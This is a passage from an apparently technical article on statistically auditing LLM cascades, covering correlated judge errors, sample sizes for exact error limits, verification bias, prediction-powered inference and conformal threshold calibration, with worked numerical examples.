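This assumes, as before, that the fallback model fails on 30% of the worker's errors and repeats the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. But the reviewer has already accepted these errors, perhaps because language models tend to make them, so the fallback model may repeat more of them. The check can't detect the errors it repeats. If the fallback model repeated 60% of all the accepted errors, it would disagree with only 14% of the second cascade's accepted answers, while the true error rate would still be 33%.

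How well the check works probably depends on how similar the models are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which implies that when one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time. Between frontier models and small open models, the correlation was only 0.07, which implies that a frontier model was wrong on about 14% of the pairs that a small model got wrong, compared with 11% of all pairs.

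A frontier fallback model may therefore be a good check on a small worker and a small reviewer. If the operator switches to a frontier reviewer to catch more errors, the fallback model may become a worse check on the errors that remain. The experiment compared pairs of judges choosing between two given answers, so it doesn't show how often all three models in a cascade would fail together.

The operator could estimate the fallback model's error rates and correct for them, as with any imperfect test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives such a correction for judges measured against human labels that contain mistakes. It requires the judge's errors to be independent of the humans' errors, but a fallback model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the reviewer's. Afrin and Shihab show that a single imperfect checker's mistakes look exactly like errors that all the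 judges share. They propose using two checkers, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact computer check and a separate model. The checkers' errors must be independent of each other and of the judges' errors.

A person who settles only the disagreements will miss the errors on which the models agree. In the second cascade, the person would confirm 213 of the 260 errors but never see the 47 on which the fallback model agreed with the worker. Medical researchers call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts generally advise against it because its estimates are biased. To find such errors, the person also has to check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.

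## How many checked answers does it take to bound the error rate?

In an audit, the operator picks answers at random and has each one checked against a source outside the cascade, such as a qualified person or an exact calculation. A check usually costs far more than a model call, so operators want to do as few as possible. The findings depend on which set of answers they sample from.

| Random sample of | What it bounds |
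|---|---|
| Accepted answers | The error rate among accepted answers and, multiplied by the accepted share, the accepted-error rate |
| The fallback model's answers | That model's error rate on the queries it receives |
| All delivered answers | The delivered error rate |
| All the worker's answers, including rejected ones | *q* and, together with the verdicts, *m* and *f* |

In the running example, an audit of only accepted answers would leave out the fallback model's 43 errors per 1,000 queries, about two-fifths of the errors that reach users. An operator who wants a single overall error rate should sample from all delivered answers. About 78 in every 100 will be accepted answers, so the sample also gives a rougher estimate of the errors the reviewer misses.

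### The exact limit

If an auditor checks *n* answers and finds *k* errors, *k*/*n* is the natural estimate of the error rate, but a lucky sample may contain too few errors. The exact upper limit, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, allows for this. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate *U* at which a sample would contain *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) *U*^*i* (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

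Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. If the auditor finds no errors, only the first term remains:

(1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05

For a limit of 1%, the number of checks, *n*, must be large enough that 0.99^*n* is at most 0.05, which takes 299 checks with no errors. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. The rule of three gives nearly the same answers without a calculator. It puts the limit at about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no errors.

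Suppose the auditor finds 8 errors in 100 accepted answers. The estimated error rate among these answers is 8%, and the upper limit is 14.0%. The records give the exact share of answers the cascade accepted. If that share was 78%, the accepted-error rate is at most 0.78 × 14.0% = 10.9%. This rules out the second cascade in the previous section, which had the same records but an accepted-error rate of 26%.

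| Errors found in accepted answers | Limit on the error rate among them | Limit on the accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 0 in 299 | 1.0% | 0.78% |
| 0 in 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.078% |
| 8 in 100 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| 80 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 7.5% |

These are one-sided limits. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, whose upper end for 8 errors in 100 is 15.2%.

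Finding no errors in 299 checks supports a 1% limit on the error rate, but that result is likely only if the true rate is well below 1%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance is just 22%. An operator who wants to allow for one error needs 473 checks to support the same limit, and allowing for three takes 773.

The operator has to choose in advance how many answers to check. Suppose the operator stops at 299 if there are no errors but continues to 473 if there is one. With a true error rate of 1%, the audit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The limit also assumes that the operator fixed the escalation threshold before seeing these labels, and it applies only to the period the sample came from.

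The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many queries the cascade handles, which favours large operators. If a check costs 40 units, the earlier figure for asking a person, 299 checks cost about 12,000 units. The cascade in the running example saves that much in 1,900 queries. An audit for a 0.1% limit would use up the savings from 19,000 queries.

### Labels on rejected work

Operators often already have labels for rejected answers, because somebody looked into the rejections. But if those are the only labels, every known error is one the reviewer caught, so the miss rate appears to be zero. Every answer known to be right is one the reviewer rejected, so the false-rejection rate appears to be 100%.

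Medical researchers call this verification bias. Since doctors mostly check positive results, a study that counts only the checked patients will make a test look better at finding disease and more prone to false alarms than it is. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

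Begg and Greenes had published a correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, the analyst uses the proportions among the checked cases to estimate how many of the unchecked ones have the disease. In the running example, suppose the operator checks all 220 rejected answers but only 39 of the 780 accepted ones:

| | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
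|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers | 220 of 220 | 140 | 140 |
| Accepted answers | 39 of 780 | 3 | 60 |

Counting only the checked answers, the reviewer seems to have missed 3 of 143 errors (2%) and rejected 80 of 116 right answers (69%). The corrected counts are 60 of 200 errors missed (30%) and 80 of 800 right answers rejected (10%), which are the true rates.

The correction depends heavily on the few missed errors in the sample. If the 39 checks had found one error instead of three, the estimated miss rate would have been 12.5%, and with five it would have been 42%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, discuss a study of a cervical cancer test in 435 women. After the correction, the study estimated that the test found 100% of cases, but it had found no missed cases in its sample. Finding one would have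 lowered the estimate to 70%.

The correction also assumes that only the reviewer's verdict affected which answers the operator checked. Checking accepted answers because users complained about them breaks this assumption, since users complain about errors they can see. The checks should also be equally good for accepted and rejected answers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. An operator would make the same mistake by having experts check rejected answers and a model check accepted ones.

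### Checking likely errors more often

If the reviewer gives scores, the operator can check more of the low-scoring accepted answers, where errors should be more common. Suppose the cascade has accepted 7,800 answers, of which 600 are wrong:

- 1,800 have low scores, and 450 of these (25%) are wrong.
- 6,000 have high scores, and 150 of these (2.5%) are wrong.

The auditor checks 200 answers from each group and finds 50 errors in the low-scoring group and 5 in the other. The combined rate is 55 errors in 400 checks, or 13.8%, nearly twice the true rate of 7.7%. To correct for the unequal sampling rates, the auditor has to weight each check by the number of answers it represents, which is 1,800/200 = 9 in the low-scoring group and 6,000/200 = 30 in the other. This gives 50 × 9 + 5 × 30 = 600 errors in 7,800 answers, or 7.7%.

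The 95% margin of error is about ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 for checking 400 randomly chosen answers. A random sample would need about 580 checks to reach ±2.2.

This advantage disappears if the errors are concentrated among the answers the reviewer rated highest. Suppose 60 of the 600 errors are in the low-scoring group and 540 are in the high-scoring one. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but its margin grows to ±3.1 points, making the 400 checks only as precise as about 280 random ones. This is a realistic danger because models can share mistakes. Language models repeated nearly all of the judge Jev's most confident errors, so a high score from one of them may be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

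This problem gets worse the more the operator trusts the scores. If the operator checked 380 low-scoring answers and 20 high-scoring ones, the chance of finding no errors among the 20 would be 15%. The estimate would then be around 60 errors instead of 600. By the exact limit, finding no errors in 20 checks only means that the error rate among high-scoring answers is probably below 14%, or 840 errors. If the operator checked none of the high-scoring answers, no weighting could account for their errors.

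Limits are also harder to calculate for weighted samples than for simple ones. A safe method is to find a 97.5% limit for each group and average the limits, weighted by group size. For the 50 and 5 errors above, this gives 11.7%. A simple random sample of 400 with 31 errors would have a limit of 10.3%, so this crude method more than cancels the gain from weighting. An operator who needs a dependable upper limit more than a good estimate may do better with a simple random sample.

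### Adding many model checks to a few human ones

A model can check far more answers than a person can, but its mistakes bias the count. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, shows how to use such a model without trusting it. The operator measures the model's bias on a small sample with true labels, and then removes that bias from its results on a large one:

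estimated error rate = share the model flags in the large sample + (true errors − flags)/*n* in the small sample

Suppose a person checks 400 random accepted answers from the running example. The fallback model answers those 400 queries and 3,000 others, and flags each accepted answer it disagrees with. It flags 7.2% of the 3,000. Of the 400, the person finds 31 errors and the fallback model flags 29 answers, so the estimated error rate is 7.2% + (31 − 29)/400 = 7.7%.

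Now suppose the fallback model repeats 60% of the accepted errors, as in the less favourable case in the previous section. It then flags only 4.0% of the 3,000 answers. In the small sample of 400, it flags 16 answers and the person finds 31 errors, a difference of 15, so the estimate is 4.0% + 15/400 = 7.75%. The human labels are needed to find the mistakes both models make, because the fallback model doesn't flag them.

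Shared mistakes do make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, compensates by giving the model's flags less weight when they predict the truth poorly, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. Rogan and Gladen's correction, which the previous section used to recover *q*, is another way to combine the two samples. The table gives approximate 95% margins for this example, in percentage points.

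| Method | Fallback model repeats 18% of accepted errors | Fallback model repeats 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±2.1 | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 | ±2.4 |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 | ±2.3 |

With the worse checker, Rogan and Gladen's correction makes the estimate worse, because it divides by 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates, and a small divisor magnifies chance variation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples when both use the same random data. They also show that, for right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

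A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the model's predictions don't depend on the labelled sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. The operator therefore shouldn't use the same 400 labels to improve the checker's prompt. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of labels in advance. The usual margins of error are approximations that work poorly when the person finds only a few errors, so an operator who hopes to show an error rate below 0.1% is safer using the exact limit calculated from the human checks.

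If a human check costs 40 units and a model check (a call to the fallback model) costs 10, the best mix of the two is only about 6% cheaper than human checks alone, even in the table's more favourable case. If a human check costs 400 units, because it requires a lawyer or a doctor, the mix costs less than half as much as human checks alone.

### A weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many true labels a judge could save if its verdicts were free and unlimited. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, an unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of:

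1/(1 − *ρ*²)

The share of labels saved is at most *ρ*². They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the judged model's answers. In that case, even the best method needs at least half as many labels as it would without the judge.

A judge can easily reach high agreement with the truth when most answers are right. If a worker gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time but is useless. A judge that catches all 50 errors but also flags 50 right answers has the same 95% agreement, yet it can save 47% of the labels, close to the maximum. A judge that flags 50 answers at random agrees with the truth about 90% of the time and, on average, gets the overall error rate right, but it saves no labels.

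Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, and the saving then slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an operator uses.

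The theorem is less restrictive for a cascade than for a laboratory evaluating its newest model, because better models exist to judge the cascade's cheap worker. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the worker, the limit rises to a factor of 2/*ε*. In the running example, 60 of the 780 accepted answers are wrong and the fallback model's check is mistaken on 18, so *ε* is 0.3 and the limit is 6.7. The actual correlation allows a factor of 3.3. If the fallback model repeats 60% of the accepted errors, this factor falls to 1.4.

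The cascade's reviewer has already judged every answer, and using its verdicts could reduce the number of labels needed to estimate *q* by about a third. But the verdicts can't reduce the number needed to estimate the error rate among accepted answers, because the reviewer gave all of those the same verdict.

Dorner and colleagues assume that the labelled answers are a simple random sample. Sampling some groups more heavily can do better, but in their tests on strong models, adding a judge to such a sample also rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half.

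### When the auditor makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the human auditor is always right, but people miss errors too, as the human graders did in Huang and colleagues' test of proof review. An operator who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them with Rogan and Gladen's formula from the previous section.

If an auditor misses 10% of errors, wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, and reports eight errors in 100 answers, the estimated true error rate is (0.08 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.02) = 6.8%. The same correction changes the upper limit from 14.0% to (0.140 − 0.02)/0.88 = 13.6%.

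Missed errors matter most when the auditor reports no errors. With no false alarms, 299 clean checks support an upper limit on the error rate of 1.1% if the auditor misses 10% of errors, and 2.5% if it misses 60%. At the 60% miss rate, supporting a limit of 1% would take 748 clean checks.

False alarms can also make the formula's estimate negative when the error rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. On labelled examples, the judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. When the judge labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. In an audit, such a zero would not show that there were no errors. Rechecking every reported error can remove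 most false alarms, but it won't find errors the judge missed.

The auditor's error rates are also estimates. The same researchers allowed for this by repeatedly simulating new counts out of 70 and 94 and recalculating the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* instead gives a formula for the interval, and recommends starting with a small pilot, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, to decide which kind to label more of. If the running example's reviewer judged all the worker's answers, nearly three-quarters of the labels should go to right answers. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so a mistake in the false-rejection rate affects the total more.

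Unlike prediction-powered inference, this correction doesn't require the labelled answers to contain the same share of errors as the answers under audit. It does require the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they can differ widely. The paper measures a judge by *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates, so a perfect judge has a *J* of 1 and a useless one has a *J* of 0. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

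The formula divides by *J*, so it multiplies any error in the judge's assumed rates by about 11 when *J* is 0.09, and by less than 2 when *J* is 0.6, as in the running example. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models picked the less accurate one with high confidence. Like Kim and colleagues, Fiedler recommends first measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a constrained estimate that lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers.

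The same failure occurs within a single cascade when the auditor shares the worker's mistakes. Suppose an auditing model misses 30% of the worker's errors overall, but 70% of those that got past the reviewer, because the reviewer has already removed the errors that models spot easily. In the running example, 7.7% of accepted answers are wrong, but the audit would give an error rate of 2.3%. Correcting for the 30% miss rate raises that estimate to only 3.3%. An accurate correction requires the 70% rate, and measuring it takes true labels on accepted answers, which the auditing model was supposed to replace.

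More checks by the same model don't help either. If it never recognises a particular misconception, 299 or even 30,000 clean checks bound only the rate of other errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that combines several imperfect labels and needs no true ones. It assumes that the labellers' errors are independent once observed features such as difficulty are accounted for. Where this is doubtful, the paper favours methods that use true labels.

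## Can an escalation threshold guarantee an error limit?

An audit estimates the error rate at a threshold the operator has already chosen. The operator can also start with an error limit and use a calibration set of labelled queries to find a threshold that meets it. The worker answers each query, the reviewer scores the answer, and a source outside the cascade establishes whether the answer is right.

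Suppose the operator has 999 labelled queries and wants accepted errors on at most 2% of future queries. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this. In a cascade, it means choosing the loosest threshold for which:

(accepted errors in the calibration set + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With *n* = 999, the threshold may accept at most 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) is exactly 2%. The operator finds this threshold by ranking the wrong answers by score and setting it just above the 20th-highest score.

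In the running example, about 200 of the 999 answers are wrong, so the error limit allows the reviewer to miss just under 10% of them. At the original threshold, the reviewer misses 30%, which is too many. At the high threshold in the earlier table, it misses 10%, which is about right, but the cost rises from 3.7 to 5.7 units per query.

### Why the limit holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration queries and the next query is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of queries are exchangeable. The condition fails if the operator labels only the queries that look interesting, or if the stream later changes.

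The argument has three steps:

1. Put the 999 calibration queries and the next query in one pool of 1,000, and rank all the wrong answers in the pool by score.
2. The next query can produce an accepted error only if its answer is wrong and scores higher than the 20th-highest wrong answer in the calibration set. At most 19 wrong calibration answers can then score as high, so the new answer is among the top 20 wrong answers in the pool.
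3. By exchangeability, the next query is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The chance that it is one of those 20 is at most 20/1,000, or 2%.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next query. Nobody knows its label yet, so the rule counts it as an accepted error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result for any bounded measure of error that meets two conditions. Making the threshold stricter must never increase the error on any query, and the strictest setting must keep every query within the limit. Accepted errors meet both conditions, because raising the threshold can only remove answers from the accepted group, and a cascade that escalates everything has no accepted errors.

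### Shared errors cost escalations

A threshold set this way is valid however correlated the worker's and reviewer's errors are, because none of these steps assumes that their errors are independent. The calibration set contains the actual worker's answers and the actual reviewer's scores, so the error count already includes any mistakes they share. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this kind of control as holding regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution.

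Correlation affects the cost instead. A reviewer that shares the worker's mistakes gives high scores to more wrong answers, so the threshold has to be higher, which makes the cascade escalate more right answers. The next table applies the 2% limit to three reviewers. The first two are the better and original reviewers from the earlier table, assuming the original is worse because it shares more of the worker's mistakes. The third gives its highest possible score to 30 of the worker's 200 wrong answers.

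| Reviewer | Accepted-error rate | Escalation rate | Cost per query | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares few mistakes | 2% | 26% | 4.1 | 7.5% |
| Shares more mistakes | 2% | 42% | 5.7 | 7.6% |
| Gives 30 wrong answers its top score | 0% | 100% | 11.5 | 6.8% |

With the third reviewer, any threshold that accepts some answers also accepts those 30 errors. The operator can therefore meet the limit only by escalating every query, which costs more than using the fallback model alone. The operator learns this from the calibration set, before any user receives a wrong answer.

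The guarantee applies only to the worker and reviewer used in calibration. The same reviewer can miss far more of one worker's errors than another's, so an operator who replaces the worker has to calibrate again. The calibration labels must also be correct. If they come from the larger model, as in Snowflake's engine, calibration can at best limit disagreement with that model.

### On average or with high probability

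The 2% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If few wrong answers in a set happen to score highly, the threshold will be too loose. If no two answers have the same score, the true accepted-error rate will be between 1.3% and 2.8% for nine in ten calibration sets, and above 2% for about 47% of all sets.

An operator who labels only one calibration set may prefer a limit that holds with high probability, such as the exact limit from the previous section. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding 12 or fewer accepted wrong answers in 999 queries would be 3.8%, and the chance of 13 or fewer would be 6.5%. For 95% confidence, the threshold may therefore accept at most 12 wrong answers instead of 19.

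The stricter threshold lowers the average accepted-error rate to 1.3% but escalates more queries. The difference between the two rules shrinks with more labels. With 9,999 labelled queries, the average rule allows 199 accepted errors and the high-probability rule allows about 176.

### Limits on other error rates

The first method doesn't apply to the error rate among accepted answers, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. Suppose a reviewer accepts 100 answers and five are wrong. If two of the wrong answers are among the ten it scored highest, tightening the threshold to keep only those ten raises the error rate from 5% to 20%.

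The delivered error rate fails both conditions, because escalating a right answer can replace it with a wrong one, and even a cascade that escalates everything delivers the fallback model's mistakes. When a stricter setting can increase the error, the rule can let the average error come arbitrarily close to its maximum, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show with a constructed case.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid both conditions by testing thresholds one at a time:

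1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each candidate, suppose that its true error rate is exactly at the limit, and calculate the chance of seeing as few errors as the calibration set contains.
3. Keep the candidates for which this chance is small enough, after allowing for the number of tests.

The allowance is necessary because one of many bad thresholds may pass by luck. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly passing any given candidate must be at most 0.05%, so a threshold could pass with no more than 6 errors in the 999 queries, instead of the 12 allowed without the correction.

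Fixed sequence testing usually loses less. The operator chooses the order of the thresholds in advance, typically from strictest to loosest, and stops testing at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because a mistake requires passing a threshold that breaks the limit. The first such threshold in the sequence has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the later ones are never tested.

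Testing thresholds in a poor order makes the search less useful but doesn't invalidate the result. When the limit is on the error rate among accepted answers, the strictest thresholds are a bad place to start because they accept too few answers to show that the limit holds. Showing a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 accepted answers, even if none are wrong. In an image classification test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration examples.

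To limit the delivered error rate, the operator also needs the fallback model's answers to the calibration queries, with labels. With 999 queries and a 10% limit, a threshold passes if the cascade would deliver at most about 84 wrong answers. The running example's high threshold has a true error rate of 7.6% and would usually pass. No threshold can meet a 5% limit, because even a perfect reviewer would leave 6.0% of queries wrong. When the limit can't be met, the procedure normally returns no threshold.

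Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on delivered errors and another on the escalation rate, by requiring a setting to pass a test for each. The operator can then choose the cheapest setting that passed, without collecting more labels.

### Agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the first of four methods designed for cascades of models or checks, uses this kind of testing. Its cascade judges which of two texts people would prefer. If the cheapest judge's confidence is above a threshold, the cascade accepts its answer. Otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the cascade abstains.

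The operator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators on the pairs the cascade judges. Jung and colleagues' method then calculates an exact upper limit on the disagreement rate at each threshold and loosens the threshold until the limit would exceed 10%. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

The guarantee doesn't require confidence scores to be accurate, but more accurate scores let the cascade judge more pairs. Jung and colleagues prompt each judge five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's preferences, and average the probabilities. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries with human preferences, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 19.6 to 3.9 percentage points.

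"Trust or Escalate" tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 500 labelled pairs to calibrate it for 90% agreement with human judgements and allowing a 10% chance of missing that target. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs. It judged 55.7% of the pairs and abstained on the rest, and more than half of its judgements came from the two cheaper models. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it never reached 90% agreement.

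The threshold was much less reliable without the margin for chance. When the researchers chose the loosest threshold that kept GPT-4's disagreement below 10% in the calibration set, it met that target on new pairs in only 47.5% of runs. The share of pairs judged was just two percentage points higher than with the cascade.

Higher targets mean many more abstentions, as further results from *Trust or Escalate* show:

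| Target agreement | Average agreement | Pairs judged |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

The guarantee doesn't cover decisions on the remaining pairs, which somebody still has to judge. It also concerns what most people prefer, which is a reasonable target for summary quality but can differ from the truth on a question of fact.

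### Accepting when one answer remains

Dou and colleagues' Conformal Cascade uses conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and limits how often the set leaves out the right one. It is the special case of conformal risk control in which an error means that the right answer is missing from the set.

The cheaper model answers each multiple-choice question 16 times, and the method keeps every option whose share of the answers reaches a cut-off. If the model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, a 50% cut-off keeps only A, which the cascade accepts. A 20% cut-off keeps both A and B, so the question goes to the stronger model, which repeats the procedure with its own cut-off.

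The cut-off comes from labelled questions. With 999 of them and a 10% limit, the right answer may fall below the cut-off on at most 99, since (99 + 1)/1,000 is 10%. By the same argument as before, the set will leave out the right answer to the next question at most 10% of the time.

A cascade of two such models can still accept wrong answers on more than 10% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the first model's sets could miss the right answer on 100, and it could accept on all 100. The second model's sets could miss on another 100. For a cascade of *K* stages, Dou and colleagues therefore prove a limit of *K* times the limit for one stage. An operator who wants 10% overall from two stages has to use 5% for each.

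They also give a condition under which the limit for one stage applies to the whole cascade. On the questions each stage answers, its set must contain the right answer at least as often as the limit requires across all questions. The calibration doesn't guarantee this, and the condition could easily fail if a model is confidently wrong about a particular kind of question.

With Llama models and a limit of 10% per stage, the sets missed the right answer on 13.0% of questions from the medical benchmark MedMCQA and 12.4% of those from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. Both rates exceed 10% by more than chance would explain, but are well within the proven limit of 20%. On the other six benchmarks reported, the rate was below 10%.

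Some of those low rates came from sets that ruled out few options. On MMLU-Pro, the small model's typical set contained all ten options, so the cascade escalated every question. The recorded miss rate was zero, even though the larger model often answered wrongly. When several options remain at the last stage, the cascade returns the most frequent one, and the guarantee doesn't cover that answer. With Phi models on AGI-Eval, a benchmark of standardised exam questions, the cascade also escalated every question and scored 45.7%, compared with 51.0% for the larger model alone.

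Conformal Cascade needs a finite list of possible answers. Applying it to essays or code would first require a way to group different wordings of the same answer, which Dou and colleagues leave for future work. They recommend at least 200 labelled questions for each stage.

### Separate limits for each stage

Sun and colleagues limit the accepted-error rate directly and divide that limit among the stages. The stages' rates add up to the rate for the whole cascade even if the models make the same mistakes, because averages can be added whether or not the errors are independent.

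Their method first uses separate labelled data to choose the thresholds and divide the error limit. It then runs the fixed cascade on new labelled queries and checks whether each stage satisfies the (errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) rule. If any stage fails, the operator replaces the cascade with a fallback policy chosen in advance.

The guarantee averages over passes and failures, counting each failure as zero accepted errors, so a cascade that passes can still exceed the limit. For example, a cascade with a true accepted-error rate of 60% and a 1% chance of passing would add only 0.6 percentage points to the average, but users would face the full 60% rate whenever it passed.

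The main experiments used three models and an error limit of 45%. That limit is very loose. On MMLU, the cheapest model was wrong on only 25.3% of the test questions, so it could have answered all of them and stayed within the limit. The table compares the cascade with its middle model, GLM-4 9B, used alone. Costs are relative to a simpler cascade that uses only confidence thresholds.

| Benchmark | Cascade's accepted-error rate | Cascade's accuracy | Cascade's cost | GLM-4 9B's accuracy | GLM-4 9B's cost |
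|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The cascade met its limit, but the single model was more accurate and cheaper on all three benchmarks. Sun and colleagues chose the 45% limit for the comparison because both their method and one with a single overall limit passed at that limit on every benchmark. The guarantee applies only if the limit is chosen before anyone sees which limits pass.

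The lowest error limits that passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. On GSM8K, a limit of 25% failed because the last stage had 11 accepted errors in 384 queries, one more than its share of the limit allowed, even though the three stages' corrected error rates added up to 18.2%. Separate limits for each stage let the operator see which stage to fix, but they can reject a cascade that would have passed an overall check.

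The MMLU results raise a further doubt, because the held-out and final test samples may not have been exchangeable. At the 45% limit, accepted errors occurred on about 40% of queries in the held-out checks but 16.7% in the final test, and chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. In this case the checks overestimated the error rate, but they could have underestimated it instead. The corresponding figures for GSM8K and HellaSwag agree closely.

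### Adjusting thresholds during use

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no calibration set. A cheap check scores each answer. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to an expensive check, such as a person or a test program, whose verdict it treats as the truth.

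The method limits the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without the expensive check and the share of right answers that it rejects without that check. These shares correspond to *m* and *f*. The system also sends a small random sample of answers from outside the uncertain range to the expensive check to measure errors there. Without this sample, a threshold could become far too loose unnoticed.

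Suppose the limit on *m* is 15%. Each time the expensive check finds a wrong answer that scored above the upper threshold, the threshold rises by 0.85 of a step. If the wrong answer scored lower, the threshold falls by 0.15 of a step. The rises and falls balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. If the system checks only one in ten of the high-scoring answers, each of those checks counts ten times to make up for the nine it skipped.

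This requires no assumption about exchangeability. The queries may change over time and may even depend on earlier verdicts. With a chosen probability, each error rate stays below its limit plus an allowance:

allowance = (1 + 2*h*/*r*)/(*hN*) + √(2 ln(4/*d*)/(*Nr*)) + ln(4/*d*)/(3*Nr*)

In the limit on *m*, *N* is the number of wrong answers so far, *h* is the step size, *r* is the smallest random checking rate, and *d* is the permitted chance of failure.

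With *h* = 0.05, *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.05, the allowance is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, so a 15% target guarantees a limit of only 50%. The allowance falls to 3 points after 100,000 wrong answers, which would take 500,000 queries in the running example. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their 15% targets, so the allowance is probably much larger than the typical overshoot.

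Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each step. Using the expensive check every time solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 expensive checks per puzzle. With both limits set at 1%, the method solved 43.1% with 2.87 expensive checks per puzzle. The cheap check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, where the cheap scores were less decisive, the method reached 60% accuracy with about 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when the expensive check was used every time.

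The limits are only as reliable as the expensive check. If the operator in the running example used agreement with the fallback model as that check, the method would count 36 wrong answers per 1,000 queries as right, because both models give the same wrong answer to those queries. These make up 18% of the worker's errors, and adjusting the thresholds would never reveal them.

### What each guarantee covers

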